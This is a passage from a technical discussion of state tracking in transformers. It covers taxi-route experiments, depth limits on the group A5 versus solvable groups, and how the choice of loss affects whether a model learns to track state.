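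Taxi routes in Manhattan illustrate how a loss may not reward a model for tracking the state. In the next-latent prediction paper, an ordinary transformer trained on these routes always chose a legal next turn in the standard test. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it continued them identically in only 65 percent of cases. When the researchers forced random detours on it, 85 percent of its routes remained valid. The additional training objective raised these figures to 71 and 95 percent, but the next-turn score could not reflect this improvement because it was already perfect for the ordinary model.

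To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary depth and list length together, on A5 and on a solvable group of the same size, with the correct product as a target at every position. If depth is the obstacle on A5, the longest list a model can follow should grow with depth, and more data or more training runs should make little difference at a fixed depth. The depth fits for A5 show this growth, but Merrill and colleagues saw similar growth for a solvable group, so the growth alone is not sufficient evidence.

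Setting the weights by hand would give a better comparison. For the solvable group, a researcher could install a constant-depth solution and then continue training. If the model stayed accurate on long lists, its depth would be sufficient, and ordinary training would have failed because it did not find the solution. For A5, a hand-built scan establishes a list length that a given number of layers can handle. If a trained model of the same size fails at or below that length, the problem is its training, regardless of the circuit bounds for longer lists.

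To test the effect of the loss, one can keep depth and length fixed and vary how much the loss depends on tracking the state. In the occasional-reveal process, adding the correct arrangement as a target at every position would increase the reward for tracking it, but would also make the solution easier to find. Weighting errors on the rare revealed tokens more heavily would increase the reward without supplying intermediate answers. If the heavier weighting alone made the model track the cups, the original loss was too weak, but if only the intermediate answers helped, the difficulty was in finding the solution.
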